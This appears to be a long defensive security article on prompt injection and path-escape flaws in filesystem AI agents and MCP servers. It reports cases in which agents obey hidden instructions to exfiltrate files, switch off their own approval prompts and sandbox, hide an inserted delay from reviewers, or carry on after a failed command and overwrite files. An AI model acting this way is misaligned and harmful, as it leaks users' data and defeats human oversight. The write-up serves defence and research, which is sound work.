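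The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, in which the agent chose automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked when the testers selected Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, however, reports that single attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. These results are compatible because the benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while PromptArmor repeated one that worked. The attack's instructions were also in a skill file, a document that tells the agent how to do a type of task, so the agent had more reason to follow them than if they had been in a price quote.

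The remaining way to leak a file is a network command. An agent with a built-in shell can read a file and upload it to a website in one command that bypasses the proxy, so Ana depends on operating system or network limits on the shell. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, allows reads and denies network access by default. This protects files only if the network limit has no gaps, and one of Anthropic's other products had such a gap.

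### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user selects but not the rest of the disk. When Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026, the virtual machine also blocked network traffic to almost all domains. Two days later, PromptArmor demonstrated a way to get a file out of the virtual machine in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

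In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word document that looked like a skill file for property work. The Word document contained instructions in tiny white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice but the model received like any other text. When the user asked for an analysis of the files, the agent followed the hidden instructions and ran a command that uploaded the largest available file, a loan estimate with financial details and partial social security numbers. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve any of this.

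The upload got through because it went to Anthropic's API. Cowork can't function without that API, so its domain was on the list of permitted destinations. The API also stores files, and the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's own API key, so the loan estimate ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. The attack worked on both models, but PromptArmor gives no success rates.

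Anthropic already knew about the route because security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat product and reported it on 25 October 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said on 30 October that this had been a mistake. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk in Cowork in January and planned to change the virtual machine and its handling of the API.

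Anthropic has since fixed this. A network proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only API requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar restriction in October, which would let the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account. The check has to happen inside the machine because a request with the attacker's key looks to Anthropic's servers like one from any other customer. The fix was in place by July 2026, when InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) described it.

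It closes only this route. In the same month, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a separate Cowork flaw that Anthropic had only partially mitigated. Anthropic has also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, so the machine's network limits don't apply to mail those servers send.

Anthropic concluded that a list of permitted domains is a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything an outsider can do through it. Ana's mail tool has the same problem, since allowing `send_mail` without conditions allows mail to any address. A useful rule therefore has to check the recipient as well as the tool's name.

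A tool-call proxy wouldn't have caught the upload, because it was a command inside the virtual machine rather than an MCP call. Even a path rule that covered the shell wouldn't have helped, because the user had asked the agent to analyze those files.

### Log-To-Leak: the task succeeds and the data leaks

After the three calls in Ana's trace, the agent can still write a good summary into `notes.md`. Ana gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to check what else the agent did. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a disclosure leaves the user's task intact.

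The attack is a form of tool poisoning. The user has connected a third-party server, and one of its tool descriptions contains a planted instruction. The agent does the user's task with legitimate servers. After the task's last tool call but before answering, the agent calls a logging tool on the attacker's server, passing it the user's request, the name of the legitimate server, that server's last response and the answer it is about to give.

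The attack works only if the host allows the extra call without a separate check that could reject it. The agent hands over the data, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the legitimate server or intercept its traffic.

The team ran 555 requests on five servers (GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance and the browser tool Playwright) with four models. Two of the 20 server-model combinations produced no usable result because GPT-5 never made a valid tool call. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and the rate was at least 80% in 15 of those combinations. When it made the call, 76.55% to 95.64% of the logged fields were accurate, depending on the combination.

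The GitHub results show how little the user's task might reveal:

| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without the attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.64% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.51% | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.89% | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data in almost every run and completed more tasks than it did without the attack. The completion rate changed by at most 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were GPT-5 on GitHub and on Mapbox, where it fell from 51.0% to 32.6%. Even there, a user who saw only failed tasks would more likely blame the model than suspect an attack.

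On the Yahoo Finance and Playwright tasks, the three models that could use the tools completed no more than about 22% even without the attack, so a completion rate that hardly changed doesn't mean the agents did the job. The results for GitHub, Mapbox and PayPal are better evidence that a finished task can hide a leak.

The models in the main tests date from 2025 or earlier. The team also reproduced the attack in two real hosts, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tried only one configuration of each. These results don't give a rate for 2026 models. None of the five servers was a filesystem server.

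On Ana's laptop, the damage would depend on her request. If she asks for a summary in `notes.md`, the last legitimate call is `write_file`, which returns only a short confirmation. If she asks a question about a document in her inbox, the last call is probably a read, which returns the document's text. The agent would then pass that text to the hostile server, even though it had read only what Ana wanted it to read.

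A test that checks only whether the agent completed the task would count many of these runs as successes. The evidence is an extra call to a server that the task didn't need. Even that call can look ordinary. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result causes a disclosure, the log contains just a successful, authorised call. A defender therefore has to check where the data went as well as whether the call was permitted.

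Defences that check the text of tool descriptions did badly against this attack. One detector marked all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. Another flagged 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, probably because ordinary descriptions also contain instructions on when and how to use a tool. Three other defences, tested on GitHub with GPT-4o, reduced the attack success rate from 62.64% to between 55.38% and 60.47%.

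Hu and colleagues instead recommend requiring separate authorisation, at the time of the call, for data transfers from one server to another. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is good, because a server's description of its own tool shouldn't be able to permit the agent to send that server somebody else's data.

### Which files a path rule can protect

A path rule works for files that Ana can name before the task starts, such as `project/.env`, private keys, and any settings file that contains an access token. The agent rarely needs to read these files, so refusing the requests does little to disrupt its work. The rule works regardless of why the agent requests the file.

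In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a scanner for hostile text in documents would have missed it. Blocking access to the credential file would have stopped every attempt, but the operating system would have to enforce the block because Claude Code can read files without MCP.

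Protecting a file by name doesn't protect copies of its contents. If Ana pasted the database password into `notes.md`, a rule for `.env` won't cover that copy, and only secret scanning has a chance of finding it.

Ordinary files that are confidential only from certain people are harder to protect. Ana's inbox contains `quote-118.txt`, which offers 40 chairs for 2,600 euros. Suppose a competing supplier sends her a quote with a planted instruction to mail back all the other quotes. The agent has to read every quote to write the summary, so a rule against reading them would break the task. Ana and her colleagues may see the price, but the competing supplier may not, and a path rule can't express that because it doesn't include the recipient.

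The loan estimate and customer records in PromptArmor's tests were files of this kind. To protect them, Ana must control what the agent sends out. She can disconnect tools that send data, limit the recipients, or require her approval for each message.

She can also protect some of these files with a path rule by putting them in their own folder. Her contracts and tax returns are already in `work-private`, outside the allowed directory, and she could protect a folder of client records inside `work/` in the same way. But if she wants the agent to summarise the client records, she has to let it read them, and whether they stay on the laptop then depends on what else the agent can reach during that task.

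## Attacks that make the agent write, overwrite or move files

A write can do harm in a single call, because another program may read the file and act on it, whereas a disclosure takes a read and then a send. If the agent adds two lines to `notes.md`, usually the worst result is that Ana reads them, but if it adds them to `.vscode/mcp.json`, her host may start whatever program those lines name, with all of Ana's permissions and none of the filesystem server's limits. Both are `write_file` calls that differ only in path and text.

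The harm can also come much later. The agent might write the file on Monday, and the host might start the program on Thursday, during a task unrelated to the document that caused the write. Closing Monday's conversation doesn't undo it.

### Files that a model obeys or a program runs

| Files | Examples | Who acts on them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `SKILL.md` | The model | At the start of a session in that folder, or when a task calls for the skill |
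| Agent and editor settings | `.vscode/mcp.json`, `~/.codex/config.toml`, `.claude/settings.json`, `tasks.json` | The host or the editor | At launch, on opening the folder, or at a set point in a session |
| Start-up and build files | `.bashrc`, `package.json`, `Makefile`, `.git/config` | The shell, package manager, build tool or Git | At the next terminal, install, build or Git command |
| Stored memory | A host's memory files, `notes.md` | The model | In any later task that loads them |

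Coding agents load instruction files automatically. `AGENTS.md` is a plain text file that developers use to explain a project to an agent, such as how to run its tests. OpenAI's Codex reads it before doing any work, according to the product documentation cited in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and, since September 2026, also reads `AGENTS.md` if there is no `CLAUDE.md`, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). A single planted file can therefore affect several products. The host loads the file directly from disk, so the load bypasses the proxy even if the agent's write passed through it.

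A skill is a folder with a `SKILL.md` file of instructions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*.

Attackers can try to change an agent's instruction files as well as attack through them. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 4,176 runs on six pairings of coding agent and model. One category of attack tries to make the agent weaken its own rules by rewriting `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or the equivalent file for the Cursor editor. The headline attack success rate is 79%, though the models tested (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) all have newer successors.

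Settings files are more dangerous because the host or editor reads the file and runs the commands in it, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade a model. Claude Code and Codex both support hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session. Datadog Security Labs reports that three malicious packages from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened the project. Editors have a similar feature in `tasks.json`. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json`, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that made the editor fetch and run code from the web. The security engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, failed to detect it for several days after it was first uploaded there.

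Start-up and build files run during ordinary work. A shell reads `.bashrc` when Ana opens a terminal, npm can run scripts named in `package.json` when she installs a project, and on a Mac a launch agent file can start a program at every login. Some settings in `.git/config`, a less suspicious-looking file, also name programs for Git to run. Manifold Security, a security firm, found that the Git commands agents issue in the background can start these programs, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack your machine*. Cloning a repository doesn't copy `.git/config`, so a hostile version has to arrive some other way, such as in a zip archive or a synced folder. An agent that can write into `.git` could also create one, and researchers have chained a filesystem server with a Git server to do this.

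The boundary of this group is blurry. `project/` contains source code, which Ana runs to test it, so in that sense a program will execute almost every file there.

Stored memory can carry an instruction from one task to another. Some hosts keep facts about the user in files that they load into later conversations, and the MCP project publishes a memory server that does the same. If the memory file is inside the allowed directory, `write_file` can change it. `notes.md` also becomes a kind of memory once Ana asks the agent to consult it.

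### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, about a case on a customer's machine. The firm's software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. According to the article, the instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file got there.

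The Downloads folder is unusual because a web page can save a file there without a click, under a name the page's author picks. David relays a check by the news site BleepingComputer, which found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asked first. Whether the customer's file arrived this way is unknown.

Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, ran the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. It contained 13 KB of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. The attack went like this:

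1. The user opens Codex in Downloads and gives it any task. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
2. Codex loads the file and follows the planted section first.
3. It adds an entry for a "project tools" MCP server to `~/.codex/config.toml`, which holds its settings for the whole computer.
4. It starts a second Codex session with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off.
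5. Codex starts its registered servers at launch, and the command behind the new entry installs the package.

The attacker's command ran in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The entry stays in the settings after the session ends, even if the user deletes `AGENTS.md`, so every later Codex session runs the command, whichever project the user opens.

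The researchers wrote a separate `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, with an instruction to make a small settings change. The change was presented as a company's internal gateway, but it redirected the agent's requests to the researchers' server. Claude made the change about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers replayed a captured token to take over the account. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports about half as the rate of code execution. Help Net Security, which quotes the researchers, reports about half for the redirect and about a fifth for code execution within the same session, which fits the described attack better. The 90% and 50% rates aren't a fair comparison of the two products because the files and goals differed, although the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

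Neither article gives the number of attempts or the product versions, so "more than 90%" could come from a dozen runs or several hundred. Cornelißen also notes that the figures come from a company with a product to sell and that nobody has checked them independently. The mechanism is better established than the rates because it relies on documented behaviour of both agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment on the research, according to VPNLab.io, though both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Forever Security argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But the companies could still do more to protect users. A host could refuse to treat Downloads as trusted, or ask before loading an instruction file that has appeared since the last session. Codex already has a similar check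 for hooks, which users must review and approve, according to Datadog Security Labs.

Ana's `inbox` also holds files from the web, so avoiding Downloads isn't enough for her. If she starts a coding agent in `inbox`, an attachment named `AGENTS.md` could have the same effect.

A tool-call proxy would probably have logged none of the Codex attack. The browser saved the file, Codex loaded it from disk and changed its settings with built-in tools, and Codex then started the new server without going through any proxy. An agent limited to Ana's filesystem server couldn't have made that change, because `~/.codex/config.toml` is outside `/home/ana/work`. But the server would allow an equivalent write to her `.vscode/mcp.json`, which is in that directory.

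### Is a launch command in the settings a design flaw?

The Codex attack worked because an MCP settings entry contains a command to run. In Ana's settings file, the entry that starts the proxy looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "servers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "tool-call-proxy",
      "args": ["--", "mcp-server-filesystem", "/home/ana/work"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs whatever program `command` names. In April 2026, OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* describes the dispute.

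OX's researchers started with GPT Researcher, a program that let users configure a local MCP server by supplying a command and its arguments. Any operating system command a user entered ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher. If the command didn't start a working MCP server, the program returned an error, but only after running the command. The researchers traced the behaviour to MCP's official software development kit. They say they used it to run commands on six companies' live services, and that their reports led to ten vulnerability records rated high or critical.

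Anthropic answered that this was expected behaviour, not a valid vulnerability, because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to urge caution with adapters that start local servers, and left securing them to the developers who use them. OX replied that "developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

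Anthropic is right that starting a local server means starting a program, and that the kit can check whether a program is an MCP server only by starting it and getting an answer. Restricting the commands to a few familiar launchers wouldn't help much, since a launcher such as `npx` can download and run almost any npm package. If a laptop's owner writes the settings herself, the command runs with permissions she already has, so she gains no new access.

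But the argument about permission holds only if the person who approves the command owns the machine. In GPT Researcher, a stranger could enter the command on somebody else's server, and the stranger's approval would not protect the server's owner. OX is right that many developers will copy the standard code without noticing this difference. A kit that refused commands from remote users unless the developer enabled them would have prevented some of those ten vulnerabilities, even if it couldn't recognise a hostile program.

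Ana's case falls between the two. She owns the laptop, but the agent may write the settings. MCP doesn't require hosts to ask before a tool call, and the filesystem server has no approval prompt. Ana therefore gives the "explicit user permission" in Anthropic's answer only if her host asks for it.

Even when a host asks the user for approval, the question may be too broad to help. In another Forever study, of browsers built into coding tools, Anthropic and Microsoft declined reports by pointing to the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a project folder. Weizman replied in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone just presses "Trust". He sells monitoring, but his point fits how people use these tools. Ana answered the folder prompt weeks ago, so it gives her no chance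 to notice that the launch command has since changed. A prompt that showed her the new command would give her something specific to judge.

On Ana's laptop, the proxy can refuse every write to `.vscode/mcp.json`, whichever company is right, because summarising an inbox never requires changing that file.

### Damage without running any code

An agent can also do serious harm to files that no program will ever run.

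Overwriting a file is the simplest case, since the server keeps no earlier version. If the file is in a synced folder, the sync program may replace colleagues' copies within minutes. Ana would quickly notice an empty `notes.md`, though, and could restore it if she has a backup.

A subtle change can survive much longer because the file still looks right. In a demonstration by NVIDIA's security team, described in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a malicious code library checked whether it was running in a Codex environment and, if so, wrote an `AGENTS.md` file. The developer then asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program. Codex did so, but also added a five-minute delay to the program's main function. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, explains that the planted instructions also had Codex add comments instructing any model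 that summarised the work to leave out the delay, so a reviewer who relied on the summary wouldn't learn of it.

OpenAI concluded that this doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. That is fair about access, since the library could already run code, as NVIDIA says. But the agent makes the change harder to trace, because it adds the delay as part of work the developer requested.

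An attacker needs much less to change a document. Suppose a planted instruction in a competing supplier's document makes the agent raise the price in `quote-118.txt` from 2,600 euros to 2,900. The file still opens, and the altered sentence still reads naturally. Ana buys from the competitor because its offer seems cheaper, and she may never compare the file with the original mail.

Moving a file can also harm Ana, even if its contents don't change. The agent could move a contract into a folder with hundreds of old downloads, or give it a meaningless name. If she has a deadline that afternoon, this is nearly as bad as deleting it. A move can also change how a file is used. If the agent moves a document from `inbox` to `project/AGENTS.md`, coding agents that work in `project` will load it as instructions.

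### Tool misuse without an attacker

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files in his current folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a destination that didn't exist. Windows treated each move as a rename, so every file took the same name and replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. The request was ordinary, and nobody had planted an instruction.

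Gupta reconstructed this afterwards from the commands and their output, so some details may be wrong, but the error is easy to make. The agent never listed the destination to check that the folder existed. On Ana's filesystem server, `move_file` fails if the destination already exists, so the second move would have failed and only one file would have been misnamed. This check works against both model mistakes and attacks, but `write_file` doesn't have it.

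OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes this kind of failure in its definition of tool misuse. Entry ASI02 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. The cause can be a prompt injection or an ambiguous instruction, and one of the examples is deleting valuable data. A separate entry, ASI01, covers attacks that change the agent's goal. Prompt Security assigns both labels to its own demonstration, in which an `AGENTS.md` file made an agent email internal data to an outsider. Gupta's case fits only ASI02, because the agent was still trying to do what he asked.

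### What the tool and the path can settle

For some calls, the name of the tool and the path are all the proxy needs:

| Call during Ana's inbox summary | What the proxy can decide |
|---|---|
| `write_file` to `.vscode/mcp.json` | Refuse, since the host runs what this file names |
| `write_file` to `inbox/AGENTS.md` | Refuse, even though no such file exists yet |
| `move_file` from `inbox/terms.txt` to `project/AGENTS.md` | Refuse because of the destination |
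| `move_file` from `.vscode` to `old-settings` | Refuse, since the folder contains a protected path |
| `edit_file` on `project/package.json` | Ask Ana, since the edit may add a command or just correct a version number |
| `write_file` to `notes.md` | Allow if the file is new, and otherwise ask Ana |

The proxy can make the first four decisions without knowing why the agent wants the change or whether the new text looks hostile. A few names and folders cover most instruction and settings files, which an agent rarely has to change. The rule for `notes.md` also depends on whether the file already exists, so the proxy has to check the disk.

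Source code is harder to protect by path. If Ana asks the agent to fix a bug, it must write to files that she will later run, and a rule blocking those writes would also block the fix. She is better protected if she tests the program in a sandbox or reviews the changes before running it.

For an ordinary document, even the full text of the call may not help. This is the change to the supplier's price:

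```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "/home/ana/work/inbox/quote-118.txt",
    "edits": [
      { "oldText": "2,600 euros", "newText": "2,900 euros" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Ana may have asked the agent to update the file after the supplier phoned her to correct the price, or the agent may have followed the competitor's planted instruction. The call is identical in both cases. A scanner can detect that one price replaced another, but it can't distinguish the two cases because the call doesn't show whether Ana requested the change.

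Ana can avoid this problem by making `inbox` read-only for the afternoon, because the agent only needs to write to `notes.md`. But the agent could still write the wrong price in its summary without changing the quote. A path rule can't prevent that, because Ana asked the agent to write to `notes.md`.

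## Calls that escape the allowed directory

Ana's contracts and tax returns are in `/home/ana/work-private`, outside the folder the agent may use. The filesystem server runs as an ordinary program under Ana's account, so the operating system lets it open any file she can. Only the server's own code limits it to `/home/ana/work`. In 2025 that code had two flaws, and the first would have given the agent access to `work-private`.

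### How a server should confine a path

The server receives a path as text and has to decide whether the file is inside `/home/ana/work`. It should first find the canonical path, which is the file's real location, because `..` and symbolic links can lead outside the directory. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so `/home/ana/work/../work-private/tax-2025.pdf` leads to a tax return outside `/home/ana/work` even though it begins with that directory. A symbolic link is an entry on the disk that points to another location. If `inbox/plans` links to `/home/ana/.ssh`, the folder with Ana's private keys, a program that opens a file under `inbox/plans` can read a key.

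The server should then compare the canonical path with the allowed directory one folder name at a time. The allowed directory is `/home/ana/work`, and the tax return is under `/home/ana/work-private`. The third folder names differ, so the server should refuse the call. Comparing the paths as plain text would wrongly allow it, because `/home/ana/work-private` begins with the characters `/home/ana/work`.

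| Path in the call | Real location | Plain text comparison | Resolve, then compare folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/work/notes.md` | The same | Allows | Allows |
| `/home/ana/work-private/tax-2025.pdf` | The same | Allows | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/work/../work-private/tax-2025.pdf` | `/home/ana/work-private/tax-2025.pdf` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/work/inbox/plans/key` | `/home/ana/.ssh/key` | Allows | Refuses |

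In Python, a correct version of these two steps is short:

```python
from pathlib import Path

allowed = Path("/home/ana/work").resolve()

def is_inside(requested: str) -> bool:
    real = (allowed / requested).resolve()
    return real.is_relative_to(allowed)
```

`resolve()` removes the `..` parts of a path and follows links, and `is_relative_to()` compares whole folder names. Developers who write their own text checks tend to make other mistakes too. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* mentions problems with encoded characters, Unicode variants and the different separators that operating systems use.

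Finally, the server must make sure that the file it opens is the file it checked. Suppose `inbox/terms.txt` is an ordinary document when the server checks it, and a moment later another program replaces it with a link to one of Ana's keys. The server then opens the key because the name has already passed the check. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, describe such races as arising between two system calls, one that checks a file's name and one that then uses it. The operating system looks up the name twice, and the file it refers to can change in between.

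On Linux, a server can avoid the second lookup by calling `openat2`, which can open a file and enforce the directory limit in one operation, according to Zealynx's *TOCTOU (Filesystem)*. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) A server can also open the allowed directory once and do all later work relative to that handle.

The MCP Python SDK includes a path-checking helper, `safe_join`, which raises an error if the resolved path leaves the base folder. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, the helper returns a path and the program then reads the file at that path. A race remains possible because what the path points to could change between the check and the read.

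For Ana, a race is probably the least likely of these failures, because the others need only a path. An attacker who can only plant text in a document can't directly swap a file at the right instant, and would need a second program on the laptop or a second tool running at the same time.

### Two flaws in the reference filesystem server

Elad Beber, a researcher at the security firm Cymulate, found and reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July. Beber explains in *EscapeRoute* that the server removed `..` from each path but then made the plain text comparison from the table above. This flaw, CVE-2025-53110, allowed listing, reading and writing in any folder whose full path began with the allowed directory's path.

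On Ana's laptop, a planted instruction could have sent the agent to `work-private`. The attacker would have had to guess the name, because the server still blocked listing `/home/ana`, which contains the folder. That isn't much protection when people use easily guessed names like `work-old` and `work-backup`.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, is more instructive because the server did check links, and then its error handling cancelled the result:

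1. The server resolved the requested path, found that the link led outside the allowed directory, and raised an "access denied" error.
2. The code around this check also had an error handler, meant for new files. A file that doesn't exist yet has no real location, so resolving its path fails, and the handler checks the parent folder instead.
3. The handler caught every error, including the refusal from step 1.
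4. It took the parent folder of the link, not of the link's target. That folder was inside the allowed directory, so the server approved the path and followed the link.

A link could therefore lead the server to any file that its account could read or write. In Beber's demonstration, the agent read `/etc/sudoers`, which controls who may act as administrator. He also used a link to write a file that macOS runs at login, and the Calculator opened at the next login. If the server had been running as administrator, the same steps could have taken over the whole computer.

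The link had to exist before the attack, though. The filesystem server has no tool for creating links, and Beber made his with a shell command. A cloned repository or an unpacked archive could realistically bring a link into Ana's `project` folder, but needing one makes this attack harder to prepare than the first. Beber put his link in a sibling folder that he created through the prefix flaw, but a link directly in the allowed directory would also have worked.

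During the tests, Claude looked up its allowed directories only after using the sibling folder. It noticed that the folder wasn't among them and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

Published records of the two flaws disagree on severity and on which versions are fixed. The GitHub-reviewed advisories rate both flaws 7.3 out of 10 ("high") and name 2025.7.1 as the version to install. OSV copies them in *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) for the prefix flaw and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) for the link flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the prefix flaw 9.6 ("critical"), using an older version of the scoring system. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) repeats GitHub's 7.3 for the link flaw and has no score of its own. The CVE record for the link flaw, in OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), also lists version 0.6.4, from the older numbering, as fixed, but the advisories don't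 recommend that version. Version 2025.7.1 and later include both fixes, whichever record is right.

The patch also dealt with a race condition in the tools that write files, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*. When the server creates a file, it now uses a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. When it changes an existing file, it writes the new text to a temporary file and then renames that file over the old one. If someone has put a link at that path in the meantime, the rename replaces the link and leaves the link's target unchanged.

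### The Git server's missing limits

Suppose Ana adds the MCP project's Git server so that the agent can commit changes to her source code. She starts it with the option `--repository /home/ana/work/project`, expecting this to limit the server to that directory. For a year, until December 2025, the option did not do so, because the server never compared it with the repository named in a call. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security firm Cyata, describes this flaw, now CVE-2025-68145, and two others that the firm found in the same server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix resolves both paths, following links, and then checks that the requested repository is inside the allowed one.

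CVE-2025-68143 concerned `git_init`, a tool that created a new repository at whatever path the call specified. If the agent created one in Ana's `.ssh` folder, the other Git tools could then treat her keys as project files and return their contents. OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) explains that the developers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server only needs to work on existing repositories.

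Through CVE-2025-68144, a request to compare two versions of a repository could overwrite any file the server could write to. Two tools, `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, expected the name of a branch or commit and passed it to the Git command unchecked. Git treats a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the output to a file. Version 2025.12.18 of the server rejects values that start with a hyphen and confirms that the name exists in the repository, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). A proxy rule that checked only arguments with "path" in their name would have let this call through.

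A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-27735, became public in February 2026. The `git_add` tool stages files, copying their contents into the repository in preparation for a commit. The tool used a Python library that accepted files from outside the repository, so a call could stage one of Ana's keys, and a later push could send the key to a remote server. According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), version 2026.1.14 fixes the flaw by using Git's own command, which rejects files from outside the repository.

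Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, and it was closed the next day as informative. Anthropic reopened it a month later, after Cyata had sent a second report that showed file overwriting and code execution. The three CVE numbers followed on 17 December. Here too the severity depends on the version of the scoring system, and The Hacker News lists the `git_init` flaw at 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4.

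### Code execution from ordinary calls

The second report showed how an agent with both the Git server and the filesystem server could run a program, although neither server has a tool for that. In outline, `git_init` created a repository in a folder that both servers could write to. The filesystem server then wrote text files there, including the repository's settings. Git's settings can name a program that processes files as Git stages them, so a later `git_add` started the program the attacker chose.

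Each of these calls is routine for a coding agent. They create a repository, save a few small text files and stage one of them. The filesystem server can't mark a file as executable, which ruled out Git's better-known hooks, the scripts that Git runs at set moments. Cyata instead used settings that don't need an executable file.

Removing `git_init` made the attack harder, but it doesn't help where a repository already exists. If `project/` is a repository, its settings are in `project/.git/config`, inside Ana's allowed directory. The agent can then change that file and stage another while both servers correctly stay within their limits. A proxy should block the write to the settings file, which it can recognise from the path alone if the policy protects everything in `.git`.

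### How common the problem is

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of MCP servers for similar flaws. They call the problem filesystem capability laundering. A tool has it if attacker-influenced text can steer the tool to files beyond what its description and deployment justify. For example, the user approves "stage these files in the project", but the server, which has all the user's permissions, reads a private key.

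The definition in symbols makes clear what counts:

- E(t, a) is the set of files that tool t reads or writes when it runs with arguments a.
- Reach(t) is everything in E(t, a) for all the arguments an attacker could bring about.
- B(t; d) is the set of reads and writes that the tool's description justifies in a particular deployment d.

The tool launders capability when Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d), meaning that at least one reachable read or write is not justified. For `read_text_file` on the unpatched filesystem server, with `/home/ana/work` as the allowed directory, B contains reads of everything in that folder. Reach also contains a read of `/home/ana/work-private/tax-2025.pdf`, which is outside that folder, so the tool launders capability. A read of `project/.env` doesn't count, because Ana's own setting permits it, even though she would dislike it.

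To prove a disclosure, the researchers need one set of arguments that makes the tool read an unjustified file and return its contents word for word. `git_add` only stages the file, so the proof needs a second call, to `git_diff_staged`, which returns the text.

Their program, MCP-FSD, started with a catalogue of nine registries:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers in the catalogue | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start | 7,222 |
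| Servers that they could triage by their tools | 4,806 |
| Triaged servers with file abilities but no filesystem label | 787 (16.4%) |
| Cases confirmed by running an attack | 150 |

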